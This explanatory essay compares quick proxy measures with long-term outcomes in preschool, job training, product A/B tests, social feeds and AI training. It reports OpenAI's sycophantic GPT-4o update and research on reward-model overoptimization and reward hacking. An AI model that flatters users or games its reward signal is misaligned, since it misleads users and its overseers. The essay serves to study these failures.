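In 2009 and 2010, some of Tennessee's public pre-kindergarten programs had more applicants from low-income families than places, so a lottery decided which of 2,990 children received an offer. Lipsey, Farran and Durkin (2018), in *Effects of the Tennessee Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior through Third Grade*, tested 1,076 of these children with their parents' consent. At the end of the pre-kindergarten year, the children who had attended did better on achievement tests than those who had not. The children who had not attended caught up during kindergarten and then generally overtook them.

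Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues (2022) followed the full group through state records in *Effects of a Statewide Pre-Kindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior through Sixth Grade*. Children who had won a place in the lottery scored lower on state tests from third grade onward than those who had not, and the gap was widest in sixth grade. They also had worse attendance and more disciplinary offenses, and more of them received special education. These results cover everyone in the lottery, whereas the early gains were measured only in children whose families consented to testing.

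This has the form of a surrogate paradox, since children who do well on tests at five tend to do well at eleven. The catching up is easy to explain, because tests for four-year-olds mostly cover letters, sounds and counting, which the other children learn in kindergarten anyway. It is much less clear why those children then pulled ahead.

In other programs, test gains faded but the children still benefited as adults. In the 1960s the Perry Preschool in Michigan taught 58 poor children, with 65 others as a control group. Its effect on IQ had disappeared by about age eight. *Lifetime Effects* (Schweinhart, Montie and colleagues, 2005) reports that by age 40, police had arrested 36% of the preschool group at least five times, compared with 55% of the control group. At that age, 60% of the preschool group earned $20,000 a year or more, compared with 40% of the control group. These figures are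 imprecise because the groups were small, but a larger study found something similar. *The Long-Term Effects of Universal Preschool in Boston* (Gray-Lobe, Pathak and Walters, 2023) compares winners and losers of admission lotteries involving more than 4,000 children. Preschool had no detectable effect on their state test scores, but it raised the share who went straight to college after high school by about eight percentage points.

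Later benefits don't always appear, however. Deming (2009) compared siblings and found that Head Start, the US federal preschool program, improved a combined index of young adults' outcomes by 0.23 standard deviations even though most of its effect on test scores had faded. Pages, Lukes and colleagues (2020) extended the analysis in *Elusive Longer-Run Impacts of Head Start* and found no significant effect on the original group's earnings and mostly negative effects on children born later.

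An evaluator who relied on test scores at age ten would have dismissed both Perry and the Boston preschools. A later measure is therefore not necessarily better if it isn't on the path to the final outcome. Behavior may have been closer to that path than test scores, since the Perry children had fewer arrests as adults and the Boston children got into less trouble at school. If so, the disciplinary records in Tennessee are more worrying than the test scores, though neither is conclusive about how those children will fare as adults.

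### The job training experiment

A US job training program went further than these preschools by rewarding its local centers for good early results. Under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982, more than 600 centers offered poor Americans classroom training, subsidized jobs with private employers and help looking for work. According to *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002), a center that met its targets could receive as much as 20% to 30% more funding. It could spend this money more freely than its regular budget, but not on staff bonuses.

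The main targets were the share of participants who had jobs and their average pay, measured either when they left the program or 13 weeks later. These figures were cheap to collect and available quickly. Estimating how much the program had helped would have taken years and caused disputes over method.

The targets were early, and they also measured how participants were doing without comparing them with similar people who had received no training. A center earned as much credit for someone who would have found a job anyway as for someone who would not have. Good training might even count against a center, because it can encourage people to continue their studies, which lowers their earnings at first and raises them later.

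A large experiment let researchers compare the targets with the program's actual effects. At 16 centers, they randomly assigned accepted applicants to a group that could use the program or a control group that could not for 18 months. They surveyed everyone about work and earnings about 18 months after assignment, and a random subsample again at about 30 months. The researchers used centers that volunteered, because too many of those they first chose at random had refused.

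Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, could not observe the program's effect on any one person. They therefore sorted adults into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, schooling, welfare receipt and training center, with separate analyses for men and women. For each group g they calculated the average short-run measure, P, and the program's later impact, Δ. The impact was the difference between people who could use the program and the control group, scaled up because around 40% of the first group never enrolled. They then fitted a line:

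Δ_g = a + bP_g + e_g

If the targets encouraged centers to serve the people they could help most, b should be positive. The table gives b for the program's impact on total earnings in dollars, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Short-run measure | Women, 18 months | Women, 30 months | Men, 18 months | Men, 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage on leaving | −578 (304) | −1,730 (1,281) | 465 (395) | −1,406 (1,653) |
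| Weekly earnings 13 weeks later | −4 (9) | −12 (37) | 7 (7) | −21 (32) |
| Employment on leaving | −118 (942) | −2,066 (3,929) | 2,543 (1,385) | 3,674 (5,869) |
| Employment 13 weeks later | 1,513 (1,482) | −1,873 (6,237) | 2,579 (2,487) | 18,716 (9,842) |

The top left figure means that for each extra dollar an hour a group of women earned on leaving, the program's effect on their earnings over 18 months was $578 smaller. The employment rows compare a group in which everyone had a job with one in which nobody did, so a difference of ten percentage points in employment corresponds to a tenth of the figure.

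Heckman and colleagues ran the same regressions for the share of months in work, bringing the total to 32. Twenty of the 32 coefficients were negative, including 15 of the 16 for women. The short-run measure explained less than 5% of the variation in impact in 25 of the regressions and never more than 12.5%. Employment was the most useful measure for men, with three positive coefficients significant at the 10% level. Measuring 13 weeks after people left, instead of on the day they left, usually made the predictions worse.

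Heckman and colleagues conclude that the targets had essentially no correlation with long-run impact. The evidence that the relation was perverse is weak. Only one of the 32 coefficients was significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce. That coefficient showed a negative relation between women's wages on leaving the program and their employment over 18 months. The targets' low explanatory power is also hard to interpret, because the impacts were estimated imprecisely. Among men, the program's effect differed significantly between groups in only one of 16 tests. If the effect really was similar for everyone, no measure could have predicted differences in it.

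However, Heckman and colleagues found six other studies of a similar question, and four of them largely support the main conclusion. One of the four divided the centers of Job Corps, a residential program for young people, into high, medium and low performers according to three years of official rankings. In a randomized trial, the rankings had no systematic relation to the centers' effects on participants over the next four years. This result is especially relevant because it compares whole centers, which are what an incentive scheme rewards.

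The study most favorable to short-run measures, of the six, examined a program that trained women on welfare as home health aides. Every short-run measure correlated in the right direction with the program's effect on earnings. Heckman and colleagues suggest this is because the program gave similar people the same training for one occupation, training that probably led few of them into further study. Early measures may therefore work better for an AI tool that does one job than for a general-purpose assistant.

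The job training results are strong evidence against judging a program by its participants' early success, but weaker evidence against judging it by a randomized comparison of early results. This limits what they imply for AI, because a company that compares ratings between two randomly assigned versions of its assistant is measuring a short-run effect, which JTPA's targets never did.

### How the training centers responded

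Some centers raised their figures without helping anyone. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Lessons for Advancing Future Performance Standards Systems*, report that centers enrolled some people only after they had found a job. Centers also chose short training arrangements that made a successful placement more likely, kept participants without jobs in ineffective "job clubs", and recorded failures on the dates that would hurt their results least. Caseworkers at one center told researchers that they paid little attention to the targets, but they still favored applicants who were likely to find work.

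In Corpus Christi, Texas, by contrast, caseworkers tended to accept applicants with poorer earnings prospects, apparently because they preferred to help the neediest.

A worked example in the notes to the 2011 study shows how a target can do harm that is hidden in later data. A center has two groups of clients and can give each either classroom training or job-search help. The example's figures for long-run impact and short-run performance are in arbitrary units.

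| Clients | Service | Long-run impact | Short-run performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Classroom training | 100 | 20 |
| Group A | Job search help | 40 | 40 |
| Group B | Classroom training | 30 | 10 |
| Group B | Job search help | 40 | 40 |

A center that wants to maximize impact gives classroom training to group A and job search help to group B, for a total impact of 140. A center that wants to meet its target gives both groups job search help, and the total falls to 80. An analyst who studies the second center's records sees two groups with the same performance and the same impact, and no evidence that group A would have gained more from classroom training.

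The JTPA experiment took place when the targets were already in use, so its data might not show losses of this kind, or any benefits. If the targets made staff work harder for everyone, the extra impact would show up in a, the constant in the regression, which the study did not interpret. Heckman and colleagues knew of only one study of this question in a job program, which found that incentives in a British agency raised productivity in small teams but not in large ones.

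Critics of JTPA worried most about *cream skimming*, or choosing applicants who will do well on the targets over those who would benefit most. There is some evidence that it happened. A study in Tennessee estimated that if eligible people had joined at random, the share placed in jobs would have fallen from 71% to 62%. But people's own choices and their lack of awareness of the program explained more of the differences in who took part than staff decisions did.

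Cream skimming seems to have caused little loss of efficiency. Heckman and colleagues tested whether people with better prospects gained less by assuming that the program didn't change anyone's earnings rank. They could then compare the median earner among people offered the program with the median earner in the control group, and do the same at every other rank. For women, the gain was zero up to the 20th percentile, where people in both groups had no earnings. It was about $800 over 18 months from there to the 90th percentile, and larger above that. A center that served women at the 70th percentile instead of the 30th would have produced about the same total gain. For men, the gain was also fairly flat across the lower half. The assumption about ranks is strong, but the comparisons between groups showed no clear loss of efficiency either.

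The finding covers only efficiency, and a center that turns away people with poor prospects may still be unfair to them. It also depends on the program affecting most people similarly. If lonely users would benefit much more from a good assistant than contented ones, a company that seeks out contented users to raise its ratings would do much less good than it could.

Given these results, Baker's model would assign most of JTPA's measures almost no weight in setting pay. The Workforce Investment Act, which replaced JTPA, still adopted similar measures.

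### When a distal scale does not move

Direct measures of distal outcomes often show no change. Suppose a company randomly gives half of its users a new assistant, and a year later both halves report the same average life satisfaction. The assistant may have made no difference to its users' lives, or it may have improved them for a while, until people got used to the improvement. Their lives may also still be better in a way the scale did not detect.

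With only 1,000 users in each half, a result of zero would be compatible with a real effect of 0.05 standard deviations. It could also be an average of benefits to some users and harm to others.

If the assistant really had no effect on life satisfaction, the company will want to know which step failed. Carruthers and colleagues recommend measuring a skill twice, once in the setting where people learned it and once in a different one. If an assistant coaches shy users in conversation, they may never get better at it, or they may improve only when talking to the assistant. Life satisfaction would stay flat in either case, but the remedies are different.

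Adaptation can mean that people's feelings really do return to their old level after a change, or that people raise their standards. A user who has made three friends might now compare life with that of more sociable people and give it the same 6 out of 10 as before. A single survey after a year can't detect either process. Surveys at two weeks, three months and six months could show a difference that appeared and then disappeared. To check for rising standards, the company could ask users in both halves to rate the life of the same fictional person. If users of the new assistant give that person a lower score than the other users do, their standards have probably risen.

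A scale may fail to register change for several reasons, but having few response options is a smaller problem than having a ceiling. If the standard deviation of life satisfaction is two points on a scale from 0 to 10, an effect of 0.05 standard deviations is a tenth of a point. Nobody can report a change that small, but the average still rises by a tenth of a point if one person in ten is close enough to the next number to move up by one. Users who already answer 10, however, cannot report any improvement.

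Even a crude scale can detect an effect in a large trial. Moving to Opportunity was a US experiment that offered poor families help to move to less poor neighborhoods. Ludwig, Duncan and colleagues (2012), in *Neighborhood Effects on the Long-Term Well-Being of Low-Income Adults*, asked the adults 10 to 15 years later whether they were very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. The moves had made them happier but had not improved their earnings or employment, so an evaluator who relied on those economic measures would have missed the benefit.

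A scale is *trait-like* if most of the variation in its scores reflects lasting differences between people, such as temperament. Suppose 70% of the variance in life satisfaction is fixed in this way, and an assistant raises the changeable part by 0.20 of its own standard deviation. The effect on the full scale is 0.20 × √0.30 = 0.11 standard deviations, so a trial needs about 1,300 people per arm instead of the 392 required for an effect of 0.20. If everyone also answers the same question before the trial, and the earlier and later scores correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier scores reduces this to about 670 per arm.

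To find out whether a scale can register change at all, the company could look at users in either half who lost a job or a spouse during the year. If even their scores hardly moved, a flat result for the assistant says little about its effect. Combining this check with repeated surveys and more specific measures would help separate the three explanations:

| Explanation | Difference in life satisfaction between the halves | Scores after a job loss or bereavement | Specific measures, such as time with friends |
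|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant has no effect | Never appears | Fall | No difference |
| People adapt | Appears, then closes | Fall, then may recover | Difference lasts |
| The scale doesn't register the change | Never appears | Hardly move | Difference lasts |

Real data may not fit any row. For example, users might spend more time with friends while life satisfaction never differs between groups, even though the scale responds to bereavement. In that case, the extra time may have been too little to matter, or something else the assistant did may have cancelled the benefit.

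Evaluators often avoid these problems by choosing outcomes that are likely to change. *Strategies for Identifying Core Components of Programs* (Cole, Knab and Forrester, 2026) includes guidance on finding such outcomes, based on a study that surveyed teenagers right after a healthy-relationships course and again six months later. This approach makes sense for comparing parts of a course. But a company that takes the same approach will stop measuring life satisfaction even when it stays flat because the product does nothing for its users.

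## Records from deployed digital products

Technology companies regularly choose between quick and slow measures, and they keep the results. Each large online platform runs at least 10,000 randomized product tests a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. In these tests, called *A/B tests*, the company randomly gives some users a changed version of the product and compares them with users of the current version. Most tests last two weeks or less, although the companies care about results over quarters or years. A small share run for months, which lets analysts compare short-term results with long-term ones.

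The slow measures in these records are mostly commercial, such as the number of people who still use the product a month or two later. The records therefore show how well quick measures predict somewhat slower ones, but not how well quick measures predict life satisfaction.

### Sensitivity and direction

In the Google study of 70 metrics, Zito and colleagues measured a metric's sensitivity by how often it moved significantly in past experiments. Their north star metric was daily active users (the number of people who use the product on a given day), averaged over the last week of each 30-day experiment.

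*Directionality* is how well the short-term effect on a metric agrees with the later effect on the north star metric. Zito and colleagues measure it mainly by the correlation between the two effects across experiments. This is the same as trial-level association in medical statistics, with product experiments in place of clinical trials.

The two properties probably trade off because the most sensitive metrics are local. Almost any change to a home page affects clicks on that page, including changes that give users no reason to come back.

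Zito and colleagues built their weighted proxies by searching for the best available correlation at each level of sensitivity. They then tested one proxy on more than 500 experiments from the following six months. When the long-term north star moved significantly, the proxy also moved significantly 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for the north star's own short-term value. The proxy never contradicted the north star in these experiments, and it contradicted it less than 1% of the time in other analyses.

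*Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (Jeunen, Pokharna and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result from the video platform ShareChat. Using three proxies that had never contradicted the north-star metric in past experiments, the company could reach the same statistical power with less than a third of the users.

These records are good evidence that a carefully chosen proxy can guide ordinary product decisions. But they include a contradiction only when both measures move by a statistically significant amount, and most product changes have effects too small for that. Zito and colleagues also expect the proxy to go out of date, so they refit its weights every five or six months. They recommend withholding all the launches that the proxy favored from one group of users, so that the company can see whether those launches helped.

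### The surrogate index

A single quick measure seldom captures every way in which a product or program affects people. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into a prediction of the long-term outcome. Their method needs two sets of data. The new experiment records who received the treatment and how they did on the short-term measures. A set of older records contains the same short-term measures and the long-term outcome, but need not say who received any treatment. The evaluator uses the older records to learn how the short-term measures predict the outcome, applies that prediction to everyone in the new experiment, and compares the average prediction in the two groups. In the simplest case, with two short-term measures,

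predicted long-term effect = γ₁ × (effect on measure 1) + γ₂ × (effect on measure 2)

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the coefficients from a regression on the older records.

The prediction is correct under three assumptions. First, treatment in the new experiment must be random, or as good as random once the evaluator adjusts for people's recorded characteristics. Second, the short-term measures must together meet the Prentice criterion, so that the treatment affects the outcome only through them and no unrecorded factor influences both the measures and the outcome. Third, people with the same characteristics and short-term results must have the same outcomes, on average, in both sets of data. Athey and colleagues call this last assumption *comparability* and say that earlier work on surrogates left it unstated. The evaluator cannot use the two sets of data to check whether the assumptions hold, because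 neither set records both treatment and outcome.

Athey and colleagues illustrate the danger with advertising. Suppose that in a company's records from past informative ads, a click raises the chance of a purchase by 10 percentage points. A clickbait ad then raises the share of people who click by 20 points. An index based on clicks alone predicts a 2-point rise in the purchase rate (0.20 × 10), although the ad has not made anyone want the product. If the index also includes time spent on the seller's site, a click might add only 2 points to the predicted chance of a purchase, and each minute on the site 4. The clickbait ad adds clicks but no minutes, so the predicted rise falls to 0.4 points (0.20 × 2). The second measure reduces the error here because the ad doesn't affect it, but a seller who also made the site hard to leave would raise both measures.

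Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a California program of the late 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, 4,405 people could use the program and 1,040 could not. The Riverside office urged people to take any job they could get, and employment rose quickly, but much of the gain later faded. Over nine years the program raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. They set aside the long-term Riverside results and tried to predict them with an index built from the records of 13,725 people in three other counties. The table compares their predictions with a simple one that assumes the average effect so far will last.

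| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After a year and a half, the index was close to the nine-year result, while the simple prediction was almost double that result. The index corrected for the fading because people in the other counties who found work early also tended to lose some of it later. This is more encouraging than the result from JTPA, whose targets had no control group. Here, a randomized comparison of early results was informative once the researchers knew how much to discount it.

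The test was also favorable to the index, because the other counties ran versions of the same program for the same kind of people in the same state, and the nine-year average includes the quarters that went into the index. When Athey and colleagues used three quarters or fewer, the treatment still predicted the outcome after adjustment for the short-term measures, so the Prentice criterion was not met. They propose a library of indices, each tested on many programs of one type, for later evaluators to use.

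### Netflix's check on 200 tests

In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried the approach on a larger scale, with 1,098 test versions of Netflix's personalization algorithms. They used the first 14 days of data on an outcome to predict each version's effect on that same outcome over 63 days. The prediction and the full 63 days of data led to the same conclusion (positive, negative or not significant) about 95% of the time.

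That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a rule that always predicted "no significant effect" at 63 days would have been right about 79% of the time. The figures for launches are more informative. Of the versions that would have been launched based on the index, 79% had a significant benefit at 63 days. These launches would have included 65% of all the versions with a significant benefit and none that turned out to be significantly harmful.

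Two-week tests may still be worthwhile even if they miss a third of the good versions. Netflix would need about 54% more tests to find as many good versions as before (1/0.65 ≈ 1.54), and two-week tests would let it run up to four times as many. But the 63-day outcome includes the first 14 days, so it overlaps with the two-week result. It is also too short to reveal harm that takes a year to appear.

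Sigerson and colleagues found wide agreement that this kind of proxy, the short-term value of the long-term outcome, is hard to outperform. The company with the AI assistant could do the equivalent by asking users about loneliness or life satisfaction after two weeks. This measure would be available early and would be as broad in content as the long-term outcome, but it would be far less responsive than a session rating.

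An index built from ordinary usage records rather than experiments can also be confounded. For example, people with a lot of free time use a product more this week and are more likely to use it next year. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that a change could then raise short-term engagement while lowering long-term retention, a problem known as the surrogate paradox. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, an internet radio service, in which estimates from non-experimental data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

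### How much weight to give the proxy

Often a company can see the north star at the end of a test, but the estimate is too noisy to act on. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, combine sensitivity and direction in one formula for this situation. They define the quality of a measure as the correlation between its estimated effect in a test and the true effect on the north star:

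quality = ρ / √(1 + N/V)

Here ρ is the correlation between true effects on the measure and true effects on the north star, V is the variance of the true effects on the measure across tests, and N is the variance that chance adds to each estimate. N shrinks as the number of users grows, so the best measure depends on the size of the test.

*Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, by Winston Chou of Netflix, simulates experiments on a proxy and a north star, the outcome the company wants. True effects have a variance of 1 on the proxy and 0.01 on the north star, and the two correlate at 0.8. With n users per arm, chance adds 50/n to the variance of the estimated effect on the proxy and 32/n to that on the north star. With 1,000 users per arm, the quality of the proxy is 0.78 and that of the north star is only 0.49. With 20,000 users per arm, the quality of the proxy is 0.80 and that of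 the north star is 0.93.

Instead of switching from one to the other, Chou blends them. The company computes a × (effect on the proxy) + (1 − a) × (effect on the north star), and launches the change if the result is more than z standard errors above zero. For tests that are large enough, the weights that earn the most on the north star are very nearly proportional to

[Σ + (1 + z²) × 2Ω/n]⁻¹ Γ

The matrix Σ describes the true effects, with variances of 1 for the proxy and 0.01 for the north star and a covariance of 0.08. Ω describes how much individual users vary, with variances of 25 for the proxy and 16 for the north star and a covariance of 8. Γ lists the covariance of each measure's true effect with the north star's, so it is (0.08, 0.01). With z = 1.645, the factor 1 + z² is 3.706.

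For 1,000 users per arm, 3.706 × 2/1,000 is 0.00741. Multiplying Ω by this and adding Σ gives a matrix with a₁ = 1 + 25 × 0.00741 = 1.1853 in the top left, c = 0.01 + 16 × 0.00741 = 0.1286 in the bottom right, and b = 0.08 + 8 × 0.00741 = 0.1393 in the other two places. To invert a symmetric two-by-two matrix, one swaps a₁ and c, changes the sign of b, and divides everything by the same number. That number doesn't affect the ratio of the weights, so it can be ignored:

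| Step | 1,000 users per arm | 20,000 users per arm |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1.1853 | 1.0093 |
| b | 0.1393 | 0.08296 |
| c | 0.1286 | 0.01593 |
| Proxy: 0.08c − 0.01b | 0.008895 | 0.000445 |
| North star: 0.01a₁ − 0.08b | 0.000709 | 0.003456 |
| Proxy's share of the total | 0.93 | 0.11 |

True effects on the proxy are typically ten times as large as those on the north star. Even with 20,000 users per arm and a weight of only 0.11, the proxy therefore contributes slightly more than the north star to the differences between blended results.

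Chou applied the rule to 15 Netflix tests with clicks as the proxy and plays as the north star metric. Clicks were about six times as sensitive as plays. At the median test size, about 5 million users per arm, the best blend gave clicks a weight of 52%. Below about 2 million users per arm, the best blend was clicks alone.

In the simulation, larger tests also make a company that looks only at the proxy more likely to launch changes that have no effect on the north star. This is because a larger test detects real movements in the proxy more reliably, including those unrelated to the north star.

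### When new changes differ from past ones

All of these methods learn from earlier product changes and assume that the next change will be similar. Tripuraneni and colleagues call this a strong assumption. They found no significant evidence against it in their 307 tests, but warn that their method may work poorly where conditions change quickly. Most of the tests behind these methods involved modest adjustments to a recommendation or personalization system.

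Suppose a company uses Chou's rule with 20,000 users per arm, and someone finds a trick that raises the proxy by 2 but lowers the north star by 0.1. Under the old relationship this would almost never happen, because a gain of 2 on the proxy went with an average gain of 0.16 on the north star, and a loss of 0.1 lies more than four standard deviations below that. The blended effect is 0.114 × 2 − 0.886 × 0.1 = 0.14, which is above the launch threshold of about 0.06, so the company would launch the change about 98% of the time. In the same test, the estimated effect on the north star would on average be 2.5 standard errors below zero, but the company would notice this warning only if it looked at the north star separately.

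Workshop participants described a similar problem. A company might find in past tests that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60. A team could then send everyone a notification every seven days, which would raise day-7 engagement without giving people any more reason to stay. Sigerson and colleagues also report general agreement that an index works only for tests of the same kind as those it was built on. An index built on tests of notifications could be badly wrong about changes to a ranking algorithm.

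A product team may discover one such trick in a year, but training searches far more widely. The covariances in Σ describe how the proxy and the north star moved together when people made ordinary improvements, so they are weak evidence about what will happen when an optimizer searches for new ways to raise the proxy.

### How often quick results reverse

Most of the workshop's participants did not consider reversals a common problem. They thought published accounts exaggerate how often reversals happen because they make better stories. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it could not find a single experiment with a significant result in one direction that later became significant in the other. The size of an effect changes more often than its sign. When Pinterest added notification badges to its app, daily use rose by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run.

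But companies usually end a test early if its effect is very large in either direction, so the long tests that support this view include few changes that looked very bad or very good at first. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

The reversals that participants did report were concentrated in a few areas, including pricing, aggressive attempts to make money from game players, and the quality or relevance of content. The last of these is the closest to what an AI assistant does. These are the main published examples:

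| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality controls, including those against clickbait, for a random group | After a month, about 0.4% more posts viewed | After two years, less activity overall |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time down 0.5% | After three months, watch time above that of the comparison group |
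| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the control group |
| Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant | People worked harder at refining their searches | People came back less often |

In each case, lower quality produced more activity at first and less later. As the Bing result shows, people who need an answer will search again if the first results are poor, so a company that counted searches might have mistaken their frustration for enthusiasm. An assistant that gives incomplete answers could raise the number of messages per session in the same way.

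The later results in the table still measure use, so a product that kept people coming back but made them worse off would look like a success in these records.

### Engagement ranking on social media

Social media feeds are the best-studied case of a system tied to quick feedback. An *engagement-based* feed predicts whether each user will click on a post, share it, reply to it or linger over it, and shows the posts with the highest predictions first. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) concludes from an earlier workshop that ranking by engagement works well by the platforms' own standards. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the next three months. Platforms could increase retention further by adding measures of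 quality and asking users about individual posts.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked whether users wanted what such a feed showed them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-based feed. They also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Each person then saw both sets in random order and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table gives the average difference between the engagement-based feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations.

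| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

In Twitter's internal tests, the engagement-based feed increased the time people spent on the service. Yet users barely preferred its tweets overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those they would have seen in the chronological feed. Users' choices about whom to follow cannot explain the difference, because both feeds depended on them.

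The study compares engagement with another proximal measure, the opinion people give immediately after reading a tweet. It did not measure any distal outcome, and people who install an extension and rate 20 tweets may differ from other users. Milli and colleagues note that a separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm on political hostility over up to three months. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes in ranking seldom affect well-being or polarization enough for a typical experiment to detect. It is therefore well established that engagement ranking promotes angry posts that many users say they don't want, but much less clear how much this harms them in the long run.

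Asking people what they want also introduces bias. When Milli and colleagues reordered the collected tweets by users' stated preferences, the feed became happier and less angry. But hostility fell mainly because tweets attacking the reader's own side disappeared, while tweets attacking the other side remained about as common.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case of quick feedback misdirecting a deployed AI assistant comes from OpenAI. In spring 2025, about 500 million people a week used its ChatGPT, then based on the model GPT-4o. On April 24, the company began releasing an update that was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions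 late on April 27 and started restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, a simple form of session rating. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favor agreeable replies. The company believes the new reward and several other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

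The update did well on OpenAI's standard behavior tests, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, by which of two replies users prefer, and by how much they use the product. Two of these measures closely resemble the reward that the company had just added to training, so a model that had learned to please its raters would do well on them. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the favorable results and launched the update.

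The only account of what happened comes from OpenAI, which describes its explanation as an early assessment. OpenAI did not publish a comparison of versions trained with and without the new reward, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs-up data contributed. It also reported no measurements of lasting effects on users, which are a question for controlled trials. The account is still strong evidence that a developer can train on a proximal measure, test on similar ones, and release a model that it withdraws within days.

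OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, but it did not explain how it would measure that satisfaction. In its later account, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to be willing to block a launch on expert judgment even when the A/B results are good.

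## Training experiments on AI models

Researchers have trained other models on a proxy while also measuring the true goal, a comparison that is missing for GPT-4o. In most of these experiments, another AI model replaces the human raters because collecting enough human judgments would cost too much.

### Over-optimizing a reward model

By 2022 developers knew that training too hard on a reward model can make a language model worse, but they had not measured the effect carefully. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large "gold" reward model to define the true goal. They trained smaller proxy models to predict which reply in a pair the gold model would choose. They then optimized against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n sampling*, in which a language model writes n replies and the proxy picks the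 highest-scoring one.

As optimization continued, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by the *KL divergence*, which describes how far the distribution of replies has moved from where it started. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 replies. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score closely followed

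best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly it erodes. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, or a choice among about 1,400 replies. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 replies, and it then held for searches of up to 60,000.

Gold scores were higher when the proxy was larger or was trained on more comparisons. A common safeguard, penalizing the model for moving far from the original, worked no better than stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They note that independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall in gold scores.

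Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimization in these methods too. The formula for reinforcement learning fits it well, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as reply length. Correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

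More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached. In their theory, the gain over the original model can be at most

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

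where σ is the standard deviation of the replies' true quality, K the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all possible replies that suit a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms in the braces is smaller sets the limit, so further optimization is useless once K exceeds what the data can support. The measured peaks fitted a straight line in √(log M) almost perfectly (R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy), though a line in log M fitted nearly as well. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues have yet to test the formula with human raters, or by training a model instead of selecting and reweighting its replies.

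These experiments concern the gap between a reward model and the ratings it is trained to predict. The gold model scores a reply immediately, as a session rating does, so it is no more distal than the proxy.

### Proxies that hold only for ordinary behavior

In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy as a measure that correlates with the true reward under a *base policy*, which is how the system behaves before optimization. Reward hacking, in their definition, occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. In one of their examples, average speed on a road correlates with shorter commutes when people drive normally, but a policy optimized for average speed earned a lower true reward than typical human driving.

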